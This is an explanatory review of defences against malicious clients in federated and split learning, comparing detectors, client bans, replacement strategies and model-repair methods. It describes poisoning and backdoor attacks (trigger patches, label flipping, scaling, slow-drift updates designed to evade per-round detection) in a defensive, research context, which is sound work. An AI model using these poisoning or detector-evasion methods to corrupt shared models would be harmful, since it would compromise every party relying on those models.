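# Detecting and replacing malicious clients in federated and split learning

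## How federated and split learning work, and what detect-and-replace assumes

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without gathering the data in one place. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the result. The operator, who runs the central server, combines these results into an improved model and sends it out for another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, whose messages and photographs are often too private to upload. Patient records are similarly spread across many health systems, and cost, privacy and regulation make them hard to pool, as Boutros wrote in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (2026). Split learning, which Gupta and Raskar proposed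 in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (2018), also leaves the data with the clients, but it divides the model so that a client runs only the first few layers and the server runs the rest.

Because the raw data never leaves the client, the operator cannot check what a client trained on, or whether it trained at all. A malicious client (called "Byzantine" in theoretical papers) deviates from the protocol to harm the model, which affects everyone who uses the shared model. One response is detect-and-replace, in which the operator identifies suspect clients and replaces them with trusted clients, or replaces their updates with updates from trusted clients. Whether this can work depends a good deal on what the operator receives during training.

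### One round of federated averaging

A neural network is a chain of layers containing adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training measures the network's errors on some examples with a loss function, then uses the gradient to adjust the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In federated averaging, an algorithm from McMahan and colleagues, the clients do most of this training.

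At the start of round $t$ the operator picks a random set of clients $S_t$ and sends each of them the current weights $w_t$. Client $k$ divides its $n_k$ examples into small batches and, for each batch $b$, takes the step $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After one or more passes over its data it returns its new weights, $w_{t+1}^k$. The operator then takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

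$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 scans would have shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ is client $k$'s update, the same rule can be written as $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k (n_k/n)\Delta_k$. The rule's weakness is that it doesn't limit the size of an update, so the smallest hospital can cancel out its share of 0.1 by multiplying its update by ten.

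In plain federated averaging, the operator sees all of each client's new weights. It can compare them with other clients' weights, or load them into a model and test them on its own data. It does not see the training examples, and it normally has to trust the client's reported number of examples, $n_k$. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined updates to the operator, so it can no longer inspect individual clients' weights.

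### Split learning and split federated learning

In one step of split learning, the client passes an input $x$ through its own layers $f_c$ to get the intermediate outputs $z = f_c(x)$, called the smashed data. It sends $z$ and the correct label to the server. The server runs the remaining layers, $\hat{y} = f_s(z)$, computes the loss $L$, and backpropagates through its layers, updating them as it goes. It then sends the gradient $\partial L / \partial z$ to the client, which continues backpropagating through its own layers. This is the ordinary chain rule split across two machines, and Gupta and Raskar showed that the result is identical to training the whole network on one machine.

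When there are several clients, they take turns training. Before a client starts, it fetches the client-side weights from whoever trained last, either directly or as an encrypted file stored on the server or with a third party. The operator therefore sees the smashed data, labels and loss for each batch, but doesn't need to see a client's weights. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) also describes a U-shaped variant in which the client keeps the last layers as well as the first, so the labels stay with the client too. A malicious client can distort the server's layers by sending false activations or labels, and can pass corrupted client-side weights to the next client.

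Taking turns is slow. Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues (2020), in *SplitFed*, removed the queue by borrowing the averaging step from federated learning, and the result is split federated learning. All clients run their layers at once and send smashed data to a main server, which processes each client's batch, returns the gradients and updates its own layers $W^S$ with a weighted average:

$$W^S_{t+1} = W^S_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \nabla \ell_k$$

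The clients finish the backward pass and send their client-side weights $W^C_k$ to a second machine, the fed server, which computes $W^C_{t+1} = \sum_k (n_k/n)\, W^C_k$. In a second version, the main server updates its layers after each client, taking the clients in random order, instead of averaging.

The main server therefore sees smashed data and labels, while the fed server sees client-side weights. An operator sees all of these only if it runs both servers, and Thapa and colleagues count this separation as a privacy benefit. Their clients also add random noise to the smashed data and to the gradients behind the weights they report, so an operator can inspect only noisy versions of the data and weights. According to *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026), the choice of where to cut the network also directly affects the balance between performance and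 privacy.

### Poisoning, backdoors and unusual but honest data

Poisoning means corrupting a model during training, which a client can do through its data or its update. In data poisoning, the client alters its training examples, say by labelling every handwritten 7 as a 1, and then follows the protocol. In update poisoning, it sends any update it chooses. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) treat data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning, since altered data produces an altered update. Some poisoned updates may be impossible to produce by altering data, and they conjecture that controlling the update directly makes for a more powerful attack.

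Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse overall. A crude example is a client that returns random numbers instead of trained weights. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The finished model then classifies green cars with that mark as birds. It still handles unmarked pictures correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

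Honest clients can also look unusual. If the training examples were assigned to clients at random, each client's average loss $F_k(w)$ would match the overall loss $f(w)$ in expectation. McMahan and colleagues call data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) when this doesn't hold, and they allow for $F_k$ being an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$. For instance, photographs of kangaroos come mostly from Australia and zoos. Avent and colleagues list several other forms: the same label can look different from place to place (parked cars under snow), people can label the same thing differently, and some clients have far more data than others. An honest client with rare data pulls the weights in a direction that few others do, and an attacker often does the same.

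### Four measures of a defence

Researchers usually test defences in simulations where they plant the attackers, so they can count the defence's mistakes. They often report four measures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the backdoor's trigger for which the model gives the attacker's answer. The true-positive rate is the share of malicious clients that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest clients that it wrongly flags.

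*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports all four. In one of its experiments, 20 clients, four of them malicious, train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The data is non-IID. Each malicious client poisons 30% of its pictures by adding a small red square in the corner as the trigger and changing the label to "automobile". The table gives the results, in per cent, with no defence and with three earlier detection methods.

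| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.25 | 99.77 | n/a | n/a |
| FLShield | 90.05 | 99.74 | 12.5 | 9.3 |
| FLAME | 83.24 | 1.91 | 99.8 | 31.9 |
| Snowball (a variant) | 69.85 | 5.03 | 100 | 87.6 |

The undefended model classifies nine in ten ordinary pictures correctly, but the attacker controls its output almost completely whenever the red square appears, so clean accuracy alone is a poor guide. The share of attackers caught is also a poor guide on its own. Snowball catches every attacker, but it also flags about 14 of the 16 honest clients, and clean accuracy falls by 20 points.

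The effect of a false-positive rate also depends on the number of honest clients. At 31.9%, FLAME wrongly flags about five honest clients in a typical round, more than the four attackers it catches. This imbalance gets worse as attackers become rarer. If ten of 1,000 clients are malicious, a detector with a false-positive rate of only 5% would flag about 50 honest ones.

### What detect-and-replace takes for granted

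A defence that finds attackers and substitutes trusted clients for them rests on four assumptions.

1. Malicious clients look like outliers. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) defines outlier clients as those whose updates differ significantly from the others, and looks for them by comparing every pair of updates after the second round, since repeated averaging makes clients more alike and blurs the signal later on. That definition has nothing to do with intent. Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues (2025), in *SecureFed*, take the further step and treat outlier patterns as frequent signs of malice. Most such methods also need an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Abacha and colleagues, for example, compute the cosine distance between updates, $1 - \langle\Delta_i, \Delta_j\rangle / (\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_j\rVert)$,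 which is 0 when two updates point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. They apply it to the layers where clients disagree most, and provisionally trust the largest cluster. If attackers formed that cluster, the honest clients would be the outliers.

2. The operator can see and score individual clients. Kavuri and colleagues build temporary models from the clients' updates and measure their loss on synthetic data. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) needs less: it tracks the loss that each client reports and looks for abrupt jumps between rounds. Scores of this kind are indirect evidence, because the server never observes a client's honesty itself, a point on which *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) builds its whole method. They also need something individual to work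 on and, if they are to build up over time, a client that the operator can recognise when it comes back.

3. Trusted substitutes with suitable data exist. The substitute can be a whole client that the operator brings in, or only part of an update. Abacha and colleagues do the latter. For each flagged client they find the trusted client with the most similar update, copy over the five layers where clients disagree most, keep the rest of the flagged client's model, and count the result at 0.3 of the normal weight. In either form the substitute has to be honest, and its data has to make up for what the flagged client would have contributed.

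4. Acting after detection is soon enough. If the operator flags a client before the averaging step, the poisoned update never enters the model. Evidence that accumulates over several rounds comes later than that, and replacing a client then changes only what happens next. Avent and colleagues cite experiments in federated meta-learning, which trains models to adapt quickly to new tasks, where a backdoor from a single attack persisted for tens of rounds. Split learning with clients in sequence leaves even less time, since the server's layers change with every batch.

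### Known hospitals and anonymous phones

Whether a system can meet these assumptions may depend on its setting, and Avent and colleagues distinguish two that are near opposite extremes. In cross-silo learning, typically 2 to 100 organisations train together, and the system can identify and contact each one and include it in every round. Seven hospitals across Europe were testing a cardiology platform of this kind, DataTools4Heart, on real clinical data in September 2026, according to ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform*. Cross-device learning, which Google's Gboard phone keyboard uses, can draw on as many as ten billion devices. The operator has no client identifiers and picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices for each round, and a given device will probably take part only once in a training run.

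The second assumption fits a hospital consortium better. Its operator knows every member, can keep a record of each one's behaviour and can call when something looks wrong, provided the members agree to let it inspect their updates one by one. Finding substitutes is difficult, though. If a consortium has only one children's hospital, no other member's data can replace its data, and the hospital may well look like an outlier from the first round. A member that takes part in every round gives the operator more evidence but also has a chance to attack every time.

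With phones, the situation is nearly the reverse. Another phone is always available, and a large crowd gives a clearer picture of what a normal update looks like. But the operator has little reason to trust the new phone more than the old one. A score that needs several rounds to settle is also useless for a device that appears once, so detection has to happen within the round, on a single update. Avent and colleagues note that one malicious client may be insignificant among devices but have enormous impact in a consortium. A company that trains on a fleet of sensors it owns falls between these two settings and might come closest to meeting all four assumptions, since it can identify every device and may have spares it can vouch for.

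Besides replacing suspected clients, operators can remove them. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes removal as running an outlier detector when the updates arrive and dropping the clients it flags. *Pigeon-SL* (2025) does something related in split learning by keeping only the most reliable group of clients. Replacing suspects, as Abacha and colleagues do, fills the gap that removal leaves. A third option is to limit what any few clients can do without identifying suspects, for instance by taking the median of the updates instead of their mean. The last is to avoid relying on knowledge of the attack. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) considers this setting, in which the server knows little about the attackers' tactics or number.

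## The case for detecting malicious clients and removing them

A filter that checks each round separately leaves attackers in the system, so they can try again in the next round. If it stops nine out of ten poisoned updates, an attacker that sends one in each of 100 rounds will get about ten into the model. If the operator also bans any client that the filter flags three times in a row, the same attacker is banned after about four rounds on average and will probably get nothing through.

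In *FedTrident*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2026) measured how much banning repeat offenders improves on filtering out suspicious updates alone. They simulated 100 vehicles training a model to judge road conditions from camera images, with 20 vehicles taking part in each of 60 rounds. Thirty of the vehicles were malicious and relabelled pictures of water-covered roads as dry. With one of the networks they tested, the undefended model mistook 30.9% of water-covered roads for dry ones. Filtering updates each round reduced this to 14.0%, and adding the ban reduced it to 3.8%, below the 5.8% measured without an attack.

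A ban works only if clients have lasting identities. These vehicles enrol with a central authority, which gives them short-lived certificates under changing pseudonyms but can trace a misbehaving vehicle and revoke its access. An anonymous phone could come back as a new client.

Removing malicious clients can also make other defences effective. Robust aggregation rules, such as taking the median of the updates, withstand only a small number of attackers in practice, so *FLDetector* (2022) proposes removing most of the attackers and using a robust rule to handle the rest.

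The case for removal depends on flagging the right clients. Detectors compare a client with others in the same round, check whether its updates follow from its earlier ones, or track its behavior over many rounds. An honest client can look suspicious on any of these checks.

### Comparing clients within a round

An attacker has to change the direction or size of its update to push the model somewhere honest training wouldn't take it. The operator can look for such changes by clustering similar updates and deciding which group to distrust.

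Deciding which group to trust is hard. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, trust the largest group, as Abacha and colleagues do, because they expect honest models to resemble each other. Liu and Papadimitratos split the clients into two groups and distrust the denser one, because vehicles that all flip the same labels tend to produce very similar updates, while honest vehicles' updates differ because they drive on different roads. Either rule could fail badly in the other's setting.

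Comparing whole updates can also bury the evidence, since label flipping leaves its clearest mark on a small part of the network. Liu and Papadimitratos look only at the output layer, which has one neuron per class. For class $l$, let $\Delta_{k,l}$ be client $k$'s change to the weights of that neuron and $\mu_l$ the average change over the round's $M$ clients. The server works out how much the clients disagree about the direction of the change, then combines this with the total size of the changes:

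$$I_l = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_k \cos(\Delta_{k,l}, \mu_l), \qquad S_l = (1 + I_l)\sum_k \lVert \Delta_{k,l} \rVert$$

It assumes the two classes with the highest scores $S_l$ are under attack, and clusters the clients using only the weights for those classes. If attackers are relabelling water as dry, their updates and those of the honest vehicles change these weights in conflicting directions.

An honest vehicle from an unusually icy region might also change one or two of these neurons far more than other vehicles do. And because the algorithm divides the clients into two groups every round, it will probably keep flagging honest clients after the operator has banned every attacker.

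### Checking a client against its own past

*FLDetector* compares each client with its own earlier updates instead of with other clients. If $g_{t-1}^i$ is the update that client $i$ sent in the previous round, and $w_{t-1}$ and $w_t$ are the shared weights then and now, the server predicts the next update as

$$\hat{g}_t^i = g_{t-1}^i + \hat{H}_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $\hat{H}_t$ is an estimate of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Computing the Hessian exactly would take far too much computation for a neural network, so the server approximates it from recent changes in the weights and updates, using L-BFGS, a standard method. If a client's real updates are inconsistent with the predictions over several rounds, the server flags the client.

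A client that keeps training on the same data should be fairly predictable, whereas an attacker that designs each update to do the most damage usually isn't. In principle, judging clients by their predictability protects honest clients with unusual data, as long as the data stays unusual in the same way. However, Cao, Jia and colleagues noted in *FedRecover* (2022) that the server uses one estimated Hessian for all clients, so its predictions are likely to be worst for the clients whose data differs most. An honest phone's updates could also suddenly differ from the predictions after it collects a batch of new photographs. A malicious client that relabels its data once and then trains normally should be about as predictable as an honest one.

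Later tests support some of these worries. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found FLDetector inaccurate in many cases and attributed this to non-IID data. Liu and Papadimitratos also call it fragile when the data is strongly non-IID or there are many attackers, although it was originally designed to handle many attackers.

### Keeping a record over many rounds

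The loss-tracking method in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* is a simpler way to use a client's history. It computes the relative change from one round to the next,

$$d_i^{(t)} = \frac{\lvert \ell_i^{(t)} - \ell_i^{(t-1)} \rvert}{\ell_i^{(t-1)}}$$

where $\ell_i^{(t)}$ is client $i$'s loss in round $t$. A very large change may mean poisoning. A tiny change while the loss is still high may mean that the client isn't really training. The server reduces a flagged client's weight for a fixed number of rounds and restores it if nothing else looks wrong. An honest client could trigger the first alarm when it gets new data, and the second if its data is hard to learn from.

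The evidence for this method is thin. The experiment had five clients, one of them malicious, training on handwritten digits for 20 rounds. Accuracy was 84% with the defence and 41% without it. But the attacker only falsified its reported loss, which plain averaging ignores, so it's unclear why the undefended model did so badly. A cleverer attacker could report a smoothly falling loss and send any update.

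In *FLARE*, Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) give each client a reputation score based on how consistently it performs, how statistically unusual its updates are, and how its behaviour changes over time. They count clients with high scores fully, give those in the middle less weight, and drop those at the bottom. They include the middle category because fixed, all-or-nothing rules can permanently exclude honest clients with network trouble or unusual data.

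To test the score, Younesi and colleagues designed an attack that blends an honest gradient with a synthetic one and adds a small drift that persists from round to round. The drift is meant to be undetectable in any single round, which is a good reason to keep records across rounds. In experiments with 100 clients, of which 5% to 30% were malicious, they report up to 16% better robustness than earlier methods. However, an attacker can exploit such records by behaving well until it has earned some trust.

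Liu and Papadimitratos use a rating to decide on bans. Each vehicle starts at 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 and gains 0.05 whenever it takes part and passes the filter. It loses 0.15 for a first failure, 0.30 for a second consecutive failure and 0.45 for a third. The server bans it when its rating reaches zero. Three consecutive failures are enough to ban a new vehicle, while an isolated failure has little effect.

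This works well against random mistakes. If the filter flags clients independently from round to round, only those it flags more than about one time in five will move towards a ban over time. But the filter is likely to make the same mistake about an honest client with unusual data every time that client appears, and a longer record then only makes the client look guiltier. In some cases, an attacker's updates may be impossible to tell apart from an honest client's, no matter how long the operator watches.

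### SafeFL's error rates

Dou and colleagues tested their own detector, SafeFL, on five image datasets. In each of the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server clusters the clients' models, averages the largest cluster and saves the result. It then uses the saved models to construct 100 synthetic training examples. It trains a saved model on the examples and adjusts them until the trained model is close to the one saved 15 rounds later. The examples don't have to resemble the clients' data, as long as honest and malicious models perform differently on them.

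From then on, the server measures each client's loss on the synthetic examples and trusts the clients in the largest cluster of losses. In another version, the server trusts only clients at or below the median loss. That rule flags half the clients no matter how many are malicious, so with 30 attackers among 100 clients it must wrongly flag at least 20 honest ones.

The experiments used 100 clients for CIFAR-10, MNIST and STL-10, 300 for FEMNIST and 400 for Tiny-ImageNet, with 30% of them malicious each time. All clients took part in every round. The malicious ones attacked in every round and knew all the other clients' models and the server's averaging rule. FEMNIST is naturally non-IID. For the other datasets, Dou and colleagues divided the clients into one group per class, gave each group half the examples of its own class, and spread the other half evenly over the remaining groups.

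The table gives some published results for SafeFL and FLDetector, in per cent. The SafeFL figures are for its clustering version under the Trim attack, which is designed to move the combined update as far as possible from its value without the attack. The FLDetector figures are for a scaling attack, in which attackers magnify their backdoored updates. Because the attacks differ, the figures can't be used to rank the two detectors.

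| Dataset | SafeFL: accuracy | SafeFL: "false positives" | SafeFL: "false negatives" | FLDetector: accuracy | FLDetector: "false positives" | FLDetector: "false negatives" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST | 100 | 0 | 0 | 94 | 10 | 4 |
| FEMNIST | 96 | 1 | 5 | 90 | 15 | 8 |
| STL-10 | 97 | 0 | 4 | 79 | 20 | 21 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 98 | 1 | 2 | 84 | 21 | 14 |

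The false-positive and false-negative labels appear to be swapped. The clearest sign is a result for FLTrust, a detector that compares clients with a model the server trains on its own data. On FEMNIST under the scaling attack, Dou and colleagues report that FLTrust has an accuracy of 82%, a false-positive rate of 60% and a false-negative rate of zero. But 70% of the clients were honest, so wrongly flagging 60% of them would have left an accuracy of only 58%. Missing 60% of the attackers and flagging no honest clients would give exactly 82%. The figures in the table are also consistent with swapped labels.

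On that reading, SafeFL wrongly flagged about 10 of the 210 honest FEMNIST clients in an average round, and FLDetector about 15 of the 70 honest STL-10 clients. SafeFL's 5% error rate is good, but it still matters over hundreds of rounds. If the mistakes were random, banning clients at their first flag would remove half the honest ones within 14 rounds.

SafeFL ignores a flagged client's model for that round only instead of banning the client, because attackers may attack in only some rounds and permanent removal could exclude honest clients. This limits the damage from a wrong flag, but also gives up the main advantage of removal.

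### Why the poison stays after the attacker has gone

Removing an attacker doesn't undo the changes it has already made to the model. *FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained a classifier on pictures of clothing with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. In certain rounds, one or five of the ten were malicious and taught the model to misclassify chosen pictures. With five attackers, both the median and the trimmed mean (an average that leaves out the most extreme values) protected the model poorly. The model also kept making these mistakes for many rounds after the attackers had stopped.

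Their explanation is that honest training may have no reason to correct the damage. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference that the attack has made to the weights by round $t$. For a single honest training step with learning rate $\eta$, it changes roughly as

$$\delta_t \approx (I - \eta H)\,\delta_{t-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ is the Hessian of the honest client's loss. If $H\delta_{t-1}$ is zero, the damage carries over unchanged. This happens when the attack has moved the weights in a direction that hardly affects the honest client's gradient. Sun and colleagues found that $H\delta$ was indeed close to zero in effective attacks. They had honest clients add noise in those directions while training, which removed most of the effect within one round on IID data and within five on non-IID data.

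Cao and colleagues point out that the operator usually can't just go back to an earlier version of the model, because it doesn't know when the attack began.

Sometimes the best evidence of which clients are malicious is available only after training. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* describes FLForensics, which starts from an input that the finished model misclassifies and uses saved checkpoints to find the clients responsible. It identified them with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every experiment. On CIFAR-10, a version that relied on the misclassified input alone wrongly flagged more than 10% of honest clients, while the full method flagged none. This is probably the strongest evidence that an operator can identify attackers reliably, but by then the model is already poisoned and the operator has to repair it.

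### Rebuilding the model from stored history

Training a new model from scratch without the attackers repairs the damage, but every remaining client has to repeat all its work. FedRecover, a method by Cao and colleagues, has the server do most of that work instead.

During the original training, the server saves every version of the shared model and every client's updates. After removing the attackers, it starts again and estimates what each remaining client would have sent:

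$$\hat{g}_t^i = \bar{g}_t^i + \tilde{H}_t^i\,(\hat{w}_t - \bar{w}_t)$$

Here $\bar{g}_t^i$ is the client's original update, $\bar{w}_t$ is the original model and $\hat{w}_t$ is the recovered model. This follows the same idea as FLDetector's prediction but uses a separate approximate Hessian for each client. Cao and colleagues found that sharing one Hessian across clients could leave the recovered model close to random guessing.

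Estimation errors can build up, so clients still compute exact updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. The server also requests an exact update whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. Over 2,000 rounds, this comes to roughly 220 rounds of training per client.

In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 clients were malicious and their backdoor worked every time. FedRecover reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1%, with an ordinary test error of 7%. Retraining gave the same results, but FedRecover needed 88% less work from the clients. Cao and colleagues prove that the gap between the rebuilt model and a retrained one eventually stays below $\eta M/(1-\sqrt{1-\eta\mu})$, where $M$ is the largest error in an estimated update and $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards. The proof assumes that the operator has found every attacker and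 that the loss has a single minimum, which is generally not true of neural networks.

This method requires extra storage on the server, up to 200 gigabytes in the experiments. Cao and colleagues estimate that a million clients, each taking part in 100 rounds with a small image model, would require about 100 terabytes. Keeping individual updates also creates a privacy risk if someone later breaks into the server. The method couldn't be used with secure aggregation. Group testing, which checks overlapping groups of clients, might still help to find attackers, but it wouldn't supply the history of individual updates that the method needs.

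### Reversing the attackers' updates

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FAUN, a method that starts from the poisoned model instead of rebuilding it. FAUN needs only each attacker's last ten updates and a small, clean proxy dataset that the operator collects.

1. The server averages each attacker's recent updates to estimate the direction in which it was pushing the model.
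2. It adjusts that direction, within a fixed limit, to do as much damage as possible on the proxy dataset.
3. It averages the results over all the attackers and removes them from the model, while honest clients continue to train. It does this for ten rounds.
4. The honest clients train for another 40 rounds to restore accuracy.

The third step follows the description in words rather than the printed formula. Ordinary training already subtracts gradients, so the formula, which subtracts the attackers' gradients, would push the model further in the attackers' direction if taken literally.

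Zhao and colleagues compared the repairs on handwritten digits, with IID data and six attackers among 20 clients. Before repair, accuracy was 70.4% under the Trim attack, and the backdoor worked 99.8% of the time.

| Repair | Accuracy after Trim attack (%) | Backdoor success (%) | Time for Trim / backdoor repair (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 96.3 | 0.5 | 124 / 124 |
| FedRecover | 92.7 | 0.5 | 790 / 744 |
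| Retraining | 97.8 | 0.3 | 406 / 406 |

FedRecover took longer than retraining here. It saves work for the clients, but the server must estimate all the missing updates, so it makes most sense when clients are phones or other weak devices. FAUN also came close to retraining on harder data. On CIFAR-10 after the Trim attack, it raised accuracy from 31.3% to 82.2%, compared with 84.5% for retraining. Its short memory could be a problem if an attacker behaves well for the last ten rounds before the operator catches it, because those updates would contain little or no trace of the attack.

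FedTrident's repair is even simpler. For each vehicle, the server keeps a running total of the updates that passed its filter. When it bans the vehicle, it divides this total by the number of clients in a round and subtracts the result from the model. This method needs far less storage than a full history, but it doesn't correct for the poison's effect on later honest updates.

The repair helped less than the ban did. On average across Liu and Papadimitratos's tests, adding the ban to the filter raised correct recognition of the attacked class by 11.3 percentage points and lowered attack success by 4.6 points. Adding the repair then raised recognition by another 4.8 points and lowered attack success by another 2.7.

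### When the operator flags the wrong client

Of the three groups, only Cao and colleagues tested their repair with a faulty list of attackers. They let the detector miss up to half the attackers, or wrongly flag up to half the honest clients. FedRecover's results were still close to those of retraining in nearly every case. The exception was plain averaging when the detector missed 40% or more of the attackers, who kept attacking whenever the server requested exact updates.

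This is reassuring about FedRecover, but less so about wrongly flagging honest clients. Retraining used the same faulty list, so it excluded the same honest clients. The clients in the test also had overlapping data, so the data from those that remained could make up for the loss of many that were removed. If a hospital consortium wrongly removes its only children's hospital, both methods will produce a model that has learned nothing from that hospital's data.

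FAUN and FedTrident could do more direct harm, because they treat everything a flagged client contributed as poison. If an honest client were flagged, FAUN would take its recent updates, exaggerate them in the most damaging direction and push the model the other way. Further training can then restore only what the model can learn from the remaining clients' data. Zhao and colleagues assume that the detector was right and don't test this case. FedTrident would subtract the honest client's accumulated contribution. Liu and Papadimitratos don't report how many honest vehicles it banned.

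FedRecover gives an operator the best chance of correcting such a mistake, because the operator can put the client back on the list and rebuild the model from the same history. With FedTrident, the operator could add the client's total back, but the model will have changed in the meantime. With FAUN, the operator would need a copy of the model from before the repair. Replacing only part of a suspect's update, as Abacha and colleagues do, would leave less to undo.

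## The case for replacing flagged clients instead of dropping them

Suppose ten honest clients train a model with a single weight. Eight have typical data and each send an update of +1. Two have rare data and each send −4, so the average is 0. A detector that looks for outliers flags these two. The average becomes 1 whether the operator drops them or replaces them with two more typical clients. It returns to 0 only if the substitutes have the same rare data and so also send −4.

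Replacement therefore corrects a wrong flag only if the substitute's data is similar to the flagged client's. If the two flagged clients were attackers with typical data, the right average would be 1, and the operator would get it whether it dropped or replaced them. New clients could still help a little, because they bring new examples and an average over ten clients is less noisy than one over eight. Copying an existing client's update adds no new examples.

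### Why dropping a client is already a kind of replacement

Wang and Xu (2022), in *Combating Client Dropout in Federated Learning via Friend Model Substitution*, worked out the general version of this example. They studied clients that drop out of a round because of a flat battery or a lost signal. If the set $A$ of the $K$ clients is still active, then

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{k \in A}\Delta_k = \frac{1}{K}\Big(\sum_{k \in A}\Delta_k + \sum_{k \notin A}\tilde{\Delta}_k\Big), \qquad \tilde{\Delta}_k = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{j \in A}\Delta_j$$

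Dropping a client has the same effect as replacing its update with the average of everyone else's. The operator therefore uses a substitute either way, and the choice between dropping and replacing depends on which substitute is better.

Wang and Xu proved a bound on how close training gets to a point where the loss stops falling. The bound gets worse as the squared errors from the substitutes add up. If at most a share $\alpha$ of the clients is missing, and any two clients' updates differ by at most $\sigma_P$ (as a root mean square), the squared error in each round is at most $\alpha^2\sigma_P^2$. In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the rare updates differ from the typical ones by 5, so the bound on the squared error is $0.04 \times 25 = 1$, equal to the squared error from dropping the two clients.

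A better substitute is a "friend", meaning a client with similar data whose updates differ by at most some smaller $\sigma_F$. This reduces the limit to $\alpha^2\sigma_F^2$. The server finds friends by averaging the cosine similarity between each pair of clients' updates over the rounds in which both took part. In one test, 20 clients belonged to five groups, with similar data within each group, and the server recovered the groups without knowing them in advance. Even when up to 70% of clients dropped out, accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 stayed close to that of full participation. The gain was smaller when the data didn't fall into clear groups.

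This is good evidence for replacing clients that have gone missing, but it doesn't carry over easily to attackers. The server can use the honest updates a phone sent before losing its signal to find other phones that resemble it. If the server does the same with an attacker's poisoned updates, the closest match may well be another attacker.

### How much accuracy removal costs

Replacing clients can only recover the accuracy lost by removing them, and in some experiments that loss was very small. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Machine Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (2019) describes a method that permanently blocks clients with too many bad updates, without replacing them. In one test, ten clients had equal shares of the data and three of them relabelled all their examples as zero. With the defence, the error was 2.96% on MNIST and 33.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.80% and 31.9%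 when nobody attacked. Losing almost a third of the data therefore raised the error by at most 0.2 percentage points on MNIST and 1.2 on CIFAR-10, and perfect substitutes couldn't have reduced it by more than that.

Similarly, *How to Forget Clients in Federated Online Learning to Rank?* (2024) found that models for ranking search results did as well with nine honest clients as with ten. However, *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) blacklisted two poisoned clients in the third round, and the final model was still less accurate. The paper attributes this to the loss of the clients' data, but this was a single attempt, and the lower accuracy could have had other causes.

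Removing a client does the most harm when it has data that no other client has, as with the only children's hospital in a consortium, but such a client also has no good substitute.

### Replacing a client with one from the same cluster

*RCSR* (Li, Zhao and Qiao, 2023) clusters all clients by data distribution. When a selected client becomes "problematic" during training, a normal client from the same cluster replaces it. This targets the right problem, because dropping clients leaves their kind of data underrepresented. Li and colleagues found that the method reduced training costs without affecting accuracy in several edge-computing scenarios, where devices near the source of the data do the training.

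RCSR is mainly a method for unreliable clients. Li and colleagues give examples of problematic clients that can't complete the training because they run short of power, have a poor connection or are vulnerable to attacks. A malicious client usually can complete it, and sends back an update that looks normal. Being vulnerable to an attack is also different from carrying one out. The cost savings are a reason to replace slow or failing devices, but they aren't evidence that RCSR can stop poisoning.

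To use RCSR against attackers, an operator would need to add a detector and a clustering method that attackers can't manipulate. Otherwise, an attacker could join any cluster by misrepresenting its data. Each cluster would also need an honest majority. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and six of them are in a cluster of ten, most of the possible substitutes in that cluster are attackers.

### How FedSurrogate works

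Abacha and colleagues designed FedSurrogate specifically to counter attackers. It replaces layers in a suspected client's model with layers from another client's model instead of bringing in a new client.

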